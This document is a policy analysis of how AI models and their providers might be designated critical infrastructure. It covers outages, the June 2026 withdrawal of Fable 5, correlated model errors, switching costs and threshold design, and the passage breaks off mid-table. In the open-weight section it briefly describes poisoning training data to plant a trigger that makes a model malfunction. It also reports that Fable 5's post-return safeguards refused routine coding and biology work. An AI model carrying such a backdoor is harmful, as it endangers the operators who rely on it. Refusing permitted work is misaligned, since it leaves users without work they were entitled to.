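On 17 November, the government added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). They supply investment software, financial data and payment technology, and none is mainly an AI developer.

No public record shows that either system has designated a company because of its AI models. A designation may still cover some models indirectly, because banks can reach many of them through the large cloud companies. The Treasury tells each company which of its services are material. If it listed hosted models for Google or Microsoft, regulators could already be overseeing those models without the public knowing.

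The absence of AI developers from these lists is weak evidence that finance could do without their models. Few firms may use the models for important functions. But regulators may also see the cloud company in the contract and miss the model developer behind it, or lack the data to make a case for designation. The British government has said that it wants only a small number of designations, which would make it cautious regardless.

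British financial regulators expect reliance on AI to grow. The Mills Review, an independent study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), predicts that much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030, according to HSF Kramer. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says that a group the Bank set up with the FCA is studying the risk of relying on a small number of outside model providers.

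### What the tests need to know

The European authorities could carry out DORA's calculations because the law requires every financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. The standard form has fields for the provider, the function it supports, the effect of losing the service and how easily the firm could replace the provider. The firm answers the replacement question by picking one of four options, from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable". The percentages in the worked example would come from thousands of such entries.

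A register's quality depends on the judgement of the firms that fill it in. A firm may never have tried to leave its AI provider, and may prefer not to tell its supervisor that it couldn't leave. A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA also suggests that many firms know too little about the AI they buy. In it, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, against 77% for systems they had built themselves, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

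The survey also shows how much depends on counting only important uses. Outside suppliers accounted for 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported. About 7% of all systems were of high materiality, meaning that they mattered most to the firm, and outsiders supplied 53% of those. Multiplying the two gives:

7% × 53% ≈ 3.7% of all reported systems

So only about one in ten of the systems from outside suppliers was of high materiality. A regulator who counted every AI contract would mostly count tools whose loss would do limited harm.

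These figures could not replace a register. They count systems, whereas DORA counts firms, and ten firms reported 43% of all the systems. The published results also don't show how many firms share a provider. Britain should have better information after 18 March 2027, when financial firms will have to report on their use of outside suppliers. HSF Kramer expects those reports to help the regulators choose which companies to recommend for designation.

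Outside finance, some of the necessary information exists, but the most important part is usually missing.

| What the test needs | Source in EU finance | Likely source elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operators in each category | Financial supervisors | Health, energy, water and transport regulators |
| Size of each operator | Assets | Hospital beds, customers, people served or calls handled |
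| Which provider supports which function | Registers of contracts | Usually no single source |
| Difficulty of replacing the provider | The firms' own ratings | Operators, if a law required them to assess it |
| Subcontractors behind the provider | Registers and the provider | The provider |

NIS2 doesn't require operators in other sectors to keep a register like DORA's, so a hospital might keep excellent records of its AI contracts without anyone combining them with other hospitals' records.

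Each sector's regulator is well placed to collect the information because it already deals with the operators and understands their work. A health regulator, for example, can judge whether a model that schedules operating theatres is more important than one that summarises patients' letters. But it would not see that the model's provider also served the region's water companies, so a central body would have to combine the regulators' information. In the United States, CISA could do this if it had enough staff. In the EU, national cybersecurity authorities could pass totals to a European body.

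Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services such as health, energy and water. Regulators would still need a way to find the suppliers that several operators share.

A basic return could be short, listing each AI service that supports an essential function, its provider, the underlying model if known, and how long the operator would need to start working without it. If 2,000 operators each reported five services, the central body would receive 10,000 entries. Operators would do most of the work, which would be hardest for small utilities that do not know which model their software uses. The law could ease that burden by requiring suppliers to disclose the model to their customers, and the largest providers to report which essential operators they serve.

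A complete list of which hospitals and power companies depend on which provider would help attackers choose targets. The central body could publish totals and keep the entries secret, much as the American government does with its lists of critical assets. That would make it harder for providers to check the figures that led to their designation, so a law would need to let each provider see and challenge the entries about its own services.

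## How much disruption would the loss of a model cause?

Operators that have never lost a model can only guess, in their register entries, how well they would cope. The closest thing to a large-scale test came in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline for almost three weeks. Shorter outages and studies of what people did during them add some evidence, but little of it comes from essential services.

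### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was for invited organisations that do cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. It disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

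The government had feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking, but it relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) puts the group at about 100 American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (DeepLearning.AI) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own platforms and soon afterwards through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most customers therefore went without Fable 5 for about 19 days.

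How much quality users lost depended on the task. Fable 5 beat its nearest substitute, Claude Opus 4.8, by only 5.7% on an index that combines many tests, according to AI Catalog. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 trailed Fable 5 by double digits on coding tests. But on a test of AI agents, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of tasks and Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it answered itself, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was not a ready alternative because OpenAI had limited its release at the request of the same administration. A hospital that chose two American providers so that each could back up the other could lose the newest models of both for the same political reason.

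No public account appears to describe an essential service stopping because of the withdrawal. A likely reason, given by the consultancy Twimbit, is that customers had had Fable 5 for only three days and most companies had not yet built anything serious on it. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a commenter who said British hospitals were piloting the model. A pilot usually runs alongside the normal way of working, so losing the model during one reveals little about dependence on it.

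The infrastructure organisations that regained Mythos 5 first may have suffered a less visible harm. Anthropic had offered its Mythos models to such organisations to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Losing Mythos 5, the newest model, could have delayed repairs, and any damage might appear months later as a break-in that an earlier repair would have prevented. The organisations could probably still use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April and which the order did not name.

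The episode shows that the most capable public model can disappear without obvious national harm, but it is a weak test of dependence. Losing a model that operators had used for a year would have been far more informative, and probably far more damaging. Operators may also get very little warning. Many plans for changing suppliers assume a notice period, but in this case customers had a few hours at most.

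### Outages and attacks

Ordinary outages are much shorter, but they affect services that customers have had time to rely on. The durations below come from the companies' own incident reports.

| Date | What failed | Approximate duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI's services | More than 10 hours | Errors and delays for many users of ChatGPT and of products built on OpenAI's models |
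| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud | More than 7 hours | Many Google services and outside customers, including Spotify and Discord |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon Web Services in Virginia | About 15 hours | Banks, messaging apps and government websites, including some in Britain |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites | Nearly 6 hours, with the worst over in about 3 | ChatGPT, Claude, X and many other sites |

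The Cloudflare outage made ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach at the same time, although competing companies run them. An operator with contracts for both would still have depended on Cloudflare to reach either one.

Outages caused by physical attacks can last longer. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites so that customers can keep running if one fails, but an attack can damage several at once. Amazon advised customers in the area to move their work to other regions. A bank or hospital that must keep its data inside its own country could not easily do that, even if the model it used was running normally elsewhere.

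These events show how often services fail and how widely the effects spread, but duration alone is a poor measure of harm. Losing a chatbot for ten hours might only inconvenience an office, while a ten-minute outage could be too long for an ambulance dispatcher.

### Using outages to measure dependence

Researchers can estimate dependence on a service by comparing people who lost it with similar people who kept it. This was possible in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools that evade internet blocks rose,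 so some of the recovery probably came from people getting around the ban.

A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, found more mixed results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. The difference between the two versions shows the risk of basing a legal threshold on one early estimate. Programmers also use AI far more heavily now than in 2023.

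Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just released news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. The drop is not evidence that the market was in danger, since investors who trade less for a few hours can trade later.

A health or emergency regulator could use the same method on services that matter more. Suppose that during an outage the average time to sort an emergency call rises from 90 to 120 seconds in dispatch centres that use the affected model, and from 90 to 95 seconds in centres that do not. The second group shows what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is:

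(120 − 90) − (95 − 90) = 25 seconds per call

The regulator would need to know beforehand which centres used which model, and would need records of every call. It could then check whether the delay changed patients' outcomes. Unlike a survey of use or an operator's own rating, such a study would measure harm directly. However, its results would apply only to outages of the same length, since a centre that manages for six hours with staff working overtime might fail on the third day.

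### When a model stays online but gets worse

A model service can stop, or it can keep running but give worse answers. In either case, many operators may fail at the same time because they use the same model. A test that counts only hours offline doesn't measure the drop in answer quality or how many operators are affected at once.

The missing part can be large. Suppose a model decides 100,000 insurance claims a day. A 12-hour outage delays 50,000 decisions, which the insurers can make once the service returns. Now suppose that the model never goes offline, but a fault makes one extra decision in every hundred wrong, and nobody notices for 30 days:

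100,000 decisions × 30 days × 1% = 30,000 wrong decisions

Some of those customers might never learn that the insurer should have paid them.

In August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose, which made some answers worse. A routine change later that month raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Engineers released a fix on 4 September, about a month after the fault began. In its review, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had not caught the problem users were reporting. In April and May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each admitted to further declines in quality after launch, according to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.

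Providers also deliberately change what a model will do. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had new safeguards that blocked some questions about cybersecurity and passed them to Opus 4.8. Users complained of refusals on basic biology and restrictions on coding, and Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would go to the older model. Refusals can matter a great deal for particular work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. A status page would have shown the service as working whether or not Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions.

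Some errors arise between the operator and the model. Many companies use a gateway, a program that directs each request to one of several providers. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a fault in which two processes updated the same conversation at once and one erased what the other had added. The model then answered without part of the conversation, while the gateway reported every request as successful. If the missing part mentioned a patient's allergy, the model could give dangerous advice even though it was working correctly.

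Shelby proposes that firms set limits for correctness as well as for time offline. A firm would regularly test the model on cases with known answers and decide in advance how many errors count as a failure. A consequence test could likewise estimate how long a fault would probably run before the operator noticed, and how many decisions the model would make in that time. Shelby acknowledges that this is harder when an outside provider runs the model, because the provider may change it without notice. Many correct answers also take a long time to emerge; a lender, for example, may not learn for a year that it approved the wrong loans.

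### When many operators make the same error

Operators that share a model also share its faults. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a model that has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any given day. If they use 100 different models that fail independently, about one hospital has a fault on an average day, and the chance of ten or more having one on the same day is less than one in a million. If they all use the same model, the average is still one hospital a day, but all 100 have the fault at once, about once every 100 days on average. A hospital with a fault then can't send patients to its neighbours, because they have the same fault.

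Adding up each operator's own expected loss would understate the danger. A regulator also has to know whether operators that share a model could help one another if it failed.

Using different models protects less against errors than against outages. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but so did the most accurate models from different companies.

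Exam questions are very different from triage or fraud checks, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of shared errors across essential operators. The result still casts doubt on the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. If both models misinterpret the same unusual symptom, their agreement will give the doctor false confidence.

### Switching to another provider

Whether an outage becomes a crisis depends largely on how easily users can replace the model. Shelby sorts a firm's uses of AI into three classes. A use is "substitutable" if the firm can switch to another model with acceptable effort and time, "degradable" if it can fall back on a simpler method such as manual work, and "irreducible" if it has no workable fallback.

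The class can change even if the model does not. In one of Shelby's invented examples, a financial firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers but keeps a contact centre with enough staff to take over. If the firm later cuts those staff, the fallback disappears, though it may stay on the firm's register. In another example, a firm replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a model, and has no fallback if it has dismantled those rules. Shelby calls a fallback that exists only on paper "fictional" and argues that firms should test fallbacks by using them. DORA's test, which relies on firms' own ratings of how hard a supplier is to replace, could easily count such a fallback as real.

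Before a regulated institution can test a rival model on its own data, it must approve the supplier, assess security, agree how the supplier will handle data and set up access controls, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026). Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, notes that institutions can reach many models only through companies with which they have no existing relationship. A bank that had already completed these steps for a second provider might switch within hours, while one that started on the day of the outage would probably need weeks.

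The best replacement also depends on the job. Hudson grouped 452 public tests by the kind of work they represent, because a model that leads on general knowledge may do poorly at checking documents against regulations, and one that programs well may handle customers badly. A regulator who saw that several models had similar overall scores could therefore overestimate how many alternatives a particular operator had.

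Operators would then have to do technical work to switch models. They write prompts, the instructions they send to a model, and adjust them until a particular model responds well. They also build agents that expect the model to call other software in a certain way. Even a new version from the same provider can break these prompts and agents. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026) lists four kinds of request that worked on Claude Opus 5 but produce an error on Opus 5.5, including requests that turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning. It also lists four changes that affect the output without producing an error. The errors are easier to deal with because engineers see them at once. Switching to another company's model would probably require at least as much adjustment.

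A gateway reduces this work by giving the operator's software one way to reach many models, but it can also make an outage worse. Pandey and Singh ran 100 AI agents through a gateway while a provider briefly returned errors. All 100 retried at the same fixed intervals and exceeded the provider's limit each time, so 25% of the requests failed permanently. Making each agent wait a random time before retrying would have spread out the load. In another case, a gateway kept counting failed requests as still running and eventually refused all new ones.

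The paper lists only five faults, three of them from the public bug reports of a single gateway, so it cannot show how common such problems are. It does show that an operator can have a backup that doesn't work. A law could require operators of essential services to turn off their main model for a day and record how long recovery took, how much work they completed and how many errors they made. A regulator would learn more from those records than from a contract with a second provider.

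### Whether rivals could take the load

A tested backup still needs computers to run on. If a large provider failed, its customers would turn to the same few rivals at the same moment. Suppose the failed provider handled 40% of all use, and its rivals, which handled the other 60%, could each take on 15% more work:

spare capacity = 15% × 60% = 9% of all use

share of displaced work that rivals could take = 9% ÷ 40% ≈ 23%

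More than three-quarters of the displaced work could not be moved to rivals, but essential services would probably account for only a small part of it. If they made up 2% of the failed provider's work, they would need less than 1% of total capacity, well within the rivals' spare 9%. Hospitals' access would then depend on whether rivals served them before less urgent users. Mobile networks in several countries already give emergency workers priority when lines are busy, and a law could require AI providers to do the same.

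Providers do not normally publish their spare capacity, but usage limits give some indication of it. In July 2026, Anthropic let subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 before they had to pay extra or change models. Willison (2026) reported that the original reason was a shortage of computing capacity, and that OpenAI appeared confident it would not have to restrict GPT-5.6 in the same way. Subscriber limits are weak evidence of how either company would treat a hospital in an emergency, but they suggest that a provider can have trouble meeting demand for its best model even when no rival has failed.

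An operator can avoid the queue by keeping a downloadable model on its own machines. It would have to buy hardware that mostly sat idle and accept lower quality on some tasks. That may be reasonable for a dispatch centre but wasteful for a billing office.

### How far essential services rely on these models

This matters only if essential services use general-purpose models for work they cannot easily do without. Much of the writing does not distinguish these models from older, specialised AI. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* gives examples such as balancing electricity loads, spotting odd behaviour on the grid and coordinating traffic. Utilities mostly do such work with purpose-built software, so a grid operator's forecasting program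 would probably keep running if every chatbot provider failed.

General-purpose models seem to be entering infrastructure in a different role, as advisers to staff. OpenMined, a non-profit, describes a range of AI uses at infrastructure operators, from dashboards for industrial control systems to recent tools in which several AI agents support decisions. Losing a model that advises staff is less serious than losing one that controls equipment, at least while the staff still know how to decide without it.

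Finance has the best figures. Shelby cites a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. About three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI, but only about a sixth of their uses involved foundation models, which include large language models. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, though few ran without human involvement. The share of uses that involve foundation models has probably grown since then.

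Hospitals, water companies and emergency services appear to have no public figures that both separate general-purpose models from other AI and show what would happen without them. An official deciding today whether losing a particular model would seriously harm a country would have good information about how often the model's provider goes offline, but very little about which pumps, wards or dispatch desks would be affected.

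## Should the threshold apply to the model, the service, the company or the data centre?

Even a regulator that knew exactly which wards, pumps and dispatch desks relied on AI would have to decide whether to designate the model, the service that runs it, the company that provides the service, or the data centre. This choice can matter more than the number in the threshold, because designating the wrong one can put the duties on someone who cannot carry them out, while a badly chosen number covers somewhat too many or too few models.

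A model on its own is only a file, so it can't have an outage, though it can contain a flaw. When a hospital loses its AI, the service that runs the model has usually failed. That service also needs servers, software to direct requests to them, safeguards and staff.

| What goes wrong | What it affects | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the parameters | Every copy of the model, whoever runs it | Usually the developer, by retraining |
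| A faulty update to the servers | One provider's service | That provider |
| Bankruptcy, or a government order against the company | Everything the company runs, and perhaps what it licenses to others | The company, a court or the government |
| Loss of power or cooling | Everything in the building | The data centre's operator |

### The model

Some duties fit the model well. A law could require the developer to test it before release, guard the parameters against theft and tampering, and warn operators about flaws discovered later. A regulator can also identify a model exactly by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file by a standard calculation, which changes if any parameter does.

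That exactness is a nuisance when providers replace their models every few months. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was the nearest substitute for customers who had lost Fable 5. Later that year, customers were adapting their software from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for developers in July, less than five months later. The British procedure for designating suppliers to the financial sector can take about six months, so OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4.5 before its designation was complete.

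Retiring a model can disrupt the people who use it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That is probably enough for an office assistant, but a hospital that has to retest a triage tool might need much longer. A longer notice period, or a duty to keep the old version running until essential operators have switched, would have to apply to a particular version of the model.

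A law could designate a model "and its successors" to avoid naming versions, but it would then have to define a successor. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises this problem for rules on frontier AI. Developers make new models by fine-tuning old ones, combining them, or surrounding them with other software. If every small adjustment counted as a new model, providers would send the regulator many pointless notices. A definition that ignored small adjustments could miss a change that mattered a great deal to one group of users.

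People also disagree about where a model ends and the system around it begins. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, and many of the model definitions describe a model only by its relation to a system. The distinction has affected real cases. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material after finding that components they had added, rather than the underlying model, had elicited it. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, it objected to the data used to train the model. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures, which did not remove any personal data the model had already absorbed.

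Infrastructure law would have the same problem. In July 2026, Fable 5's new safeguards began passing some questions to an older model. A utility using Fable 5 could have noticed worse answers even if Anthropic had not changed any of the model's parameters, and a duty to report changes to "the model" might not have applied.

### The service

A threshold for the service would deal with that case because it would apply to what the operator receives. It also suits the duties that infrastructure law most often imposes, such as staying online, reporting incidents, warning customers before changes and giving hospitals priority when capacity is short.

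One model can reach operators through several services. Anthropic sells Claude directly, and customers can also get it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A fault in one service may barely affect the others. According to Anthropic's review, a routing fault in August 2025 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on its own platform in the worst hour, but peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

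A hospital that could reach Claude through both Anthropic and Amazon would have been well protected against that fault, but would have had no protection in June 2026, when the government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 everywhere. A flaw in the model's parameters would also affect every channel.

Whether the threshold applies to the model or the service affects how a regulator should count users. Suppose 60 hospitals buy a model from its developer, another 50 buy it through one cloud provider and another 40 through a second, and the law covers any service that at least 100 hospitals depend on. None of the three services qualifies, although 150 hospitals depend on the same model. The regulator could fix this by recording which model each service uses and adding up the users for each model.

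Contracts can hide the connection too. A hospital may buy scheduling software from a small supplier, which rents a model from a cloud company, which licenses it from the developer. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill includes a power to designate critical suppliers. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed extending it to companies that supply an operator "through one or more intermediaries" (UK Parliament's *Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee*). Without such wording, a regulator might be able to designate the scheduling company but not the developer whose model it depends on.

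Other proposed amendments show that the question is unsettled. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers proposals up to late August, includes one from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones to add "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service. They wanted the government to say whether the definition already included large language models. Lord Ravensdale proposed that nobody should become a critical supplier solely for serving a single operator, and that regulators should weigh how many operators rely on the supplier and how easily they could replace it. That would keep the list of critical suppliers short, but it could exclude a company whose model sorts emergency calls for one very large city.

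### The company

Only a person or an organisation can owe a legal duty, so even a threshold for models or services imposes duties on a company. A legislature could also base the threshold on characteristics of the company itself.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are concerned with dangerous frontier AI, make the fullest case for applying the threshold to the company. They note that compute thresholds miss capable small models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, and that some dangers have nothing to do with any particular model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

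They also reject making the use of AI the main test, because that would burden far more people. A Texas bill from 2025 would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs or services. On their reading, it might have applied to a small business that advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer instead, because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and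 development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Much of this argument also applies to infrastructure, because a hospital depends on what its provider does every day after the sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that an attack on a widely used AI system could make systems fail across the economy even if the model had no dangerous abilities. Their approach would also ease the problem of versions, because a covered company would report at regular intervals and whenever it made a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model. An infrastructure law could require the same for any change likely to affect essential operators.

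The spending test does not transfer well to critical infrastructure, however. It would cover a laboratory that spent $2 billion on research and had no customers, but not a small firm that supplied every ambulance service in the country. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a similar gap in their own field, where a test aimed at the largest developers would miss dangerous abilities if these spread to models well behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer to this problem.

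Supporters of a company-level spending threshold have a better reply to the objection that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below it. Banking and labour law already contain tests for treating companies under common control as one, and evasion would be easy to spot because so few firms develop frontier models.

State laws use revenue instead. California's Senate Bill 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and New York's amended act uses the same figure. Revenue is a closer measure of dependence than research spending because it reflects what customers pay, but it does not measure how badly they need the service. A supplier that charged 200 dispatch centres $100,000 a year each would earn $20 million from them, one twenty-fifth of the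 threshold, even if none of the centres could work without its service.

Kanishka Narayan, the British technology minister handling the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in committee, conceded in February 2026 that size was "not a complete or perfect proxy" for risk, and said the power to designate critical suppliers would cover smaller firms (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026)).

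A designated provider could also go bankrupt, and its duties would then do little for the hospitals that still needed the model. The law could require each designated provider to deposit the model's parameters and operating software with a third party that had permission, and enough computers, to keep the service going, though the computers would be the main expense.

### The data centre

Data centres are the only one of the four that Britain has designated as a class. The government made them part of the country's critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). But a UK Government policy paper, also titled *Data centres* and updated in March 2026, acknowledged that the sector still had no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or resilience.

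The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centres according to their rated IT load, the power supplied to the installed computing equipment in normal operation. The threshold would be 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for a centre that serves only its owner. Operators of centres above the threshold would have to register with the communications regulator, Ofcom, manage risks to their service and report significant incidents, including some near misses.

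The bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The duties for data centres would then need secondary legislation to take effect.

A megawatt threshold is about as clear as a threshold can be, since an operator can find the answer in its own engineering records. But it says very little about which AI services matter. Four servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips apiece could hold a trillion-parameter model, and at roughly 10 kilowatts per server they would draw:

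4 × 10 kilowatts = 40 kilowatts

That is a twenty-fifth of the lower threshold. A region's dispatch service could run on a few racks in a building too small for the law to cover, while a 20-megawatt centre that processed holiday photographs would be covered.

In the government's own case study, two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed in the heatwave of July 2022, and most clinical computer systems went down at three hospitals. If the trust owned those centres and used them only for its own work, they would have to reach 10 megawatts to qualify, far more than a hospital's computer rooms normally draw. Below that threshold, the trust might have duties as a healthcare provider but would have none as a data centre operator. Baroness Kidron proposed closing this gap by letting Ofcom cover a centre of any size if an incident there would probably have a significant effect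 on the economy or daily life.

Losing a large data centre may do little harm if the cloud company runs the same model at other sites with enough spare capacity. Duties on data centres protect against fire, flood, heat and power cuts, but not against bad answers from the models inside them.

Singapore's parliament passed a bill in October 2026 that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres to have a licence. The bill lets the regulator fine firms up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore (Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*).

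King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains two bills that US Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026, one for data centres and one for frontier models. The first would cover data centres with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they ran AI. Operators would have to disclose their water and electricity use, the type and capacity of their backup power, and the fuel they kept on site. The bill is mainly meant to inform local communities and reform a tax break, but the figures on backup power would also help a regulator judge how long a centre could survive a blackout. Because these figures would be public, an attacker could read them too.

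The tax provisions use a different test. They apply to a data centre with at least one graphics chip if "at least 20 percent" of the centre is used for AI. The bill doesn't say whether that share is measured by floor space, electricity or computing, so an operator that knows its exact power demand could still be unsure whether the provisions apply.

Warner's other bill would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. It defines these models by their performance on dangerous tasks and includes systems that combine several models, which avoids part of the argument about what counts as a single model. Developers would have to hand over the parameters and the software needed to run them, and enter the model in a public registry. The penalty for refusing access would be at least $100,000 a day.

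*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, also lists a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modelled on aviation's. The law firm King & Spalding thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their existing form before the congressional session ended. The two bills cover models before release and data centres. As the firm describes them, neither would require anyone to keep a service running for a hospital.

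### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so a hospital may run a copy on its own servers without an outside service, a contract with the developer or a data centre large enough to meet a threshold.

This arrangement helps continuity because no company can switch the model off. A hospital using a downloaded model in June 2026 would have been unaffected by the order that removed Fable 5. However, the arrangement also prevents any company from correcting every copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an attack in which someone plants malicious text in a model's training data so that the model malfunctions when a particular event occurs later. Every copy of the file would carry that flaw, and versions adapted by other companies might too. The developer could publish a corrected file but might not know who needed it.

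Free software has long had a similar problem. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging component that volunteers maintained and thousands of products contained. The volunteers issued a fix almost at once and CISA ordered federal agencies to act, but many organisations did not know which of their products included Log4j. Correcting a model could take even longer, because retraining may change answers unrelated to the flaw, so each hospital would have to test the new version before relying on it.

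Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a clause the British government proposed in October 2026 would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Smith, who opposes the clause, says that if an energy company built on an open-weight model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers. The developer could reply that publishing a model for free does not make it anyone's supplier. Even if that argument failed, a British regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no business in Britain.

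Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Those figures cover releases in general and do not show what effect an infrastructure law would have. Still, a duty that drove developers away would leave British hospitals with fewer alternatives, contrary to the law's purpose.

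Several parties could nevertheless carry some of the duties:

- **The developer** can test the model before publishing it, provide fingerprints so that users can detect tampering, accept reports of flaws and issue warnings. It cannot recall the file.
- **A site that distributes models** can mark a flawed version, keep a sound one available and alert the accounts that downloaded it.
- **A company that hosts the model or builds it into a product** can take on the same duties as any other provider, because it has customers, contracts and control over updates.
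- **The operator** can record which version it runs, watch for warnings and maintain a fallback.

The developer's duties would probably have to be light. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 offers a precedent in its rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations that support free software without selling it as a product. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the act exempts them from fines. The heavier duties fit the company that resells the model, because it earns money from the hospital and, unlike the original developer, can usually update the product.

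Among operators that download a model themselves, a large hospital group might have engineers who can examine and repair it, but a small water company almost certainly would not. If fifty operators without such engineers ran the same model and its developer had closed, nobody would fix a flaw unless a public body paid someone to do it. The only other safe course would be for all fifty to stop using the model.

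## What would each rule cover, and can the criteria be combined?

The differences between the thresholds are easiest to see when a regulator applies each one to the same models. The five below are invented.

| Model | Training compute | Parameters | Who depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^26 | 2 trillion | Nobody outside its developer, which uses it only in-house |
| B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 70 billion | Hospitals and insurers, which built their work around it years ago and would struggle to replace it |
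| C | 8 × 10^25 | 500 billion | Hundreds of millions of users, whom rivals could take over within hours |
| D | 3 × 10^25 | 600 billion | Operators that run their own copies of its published parameters |
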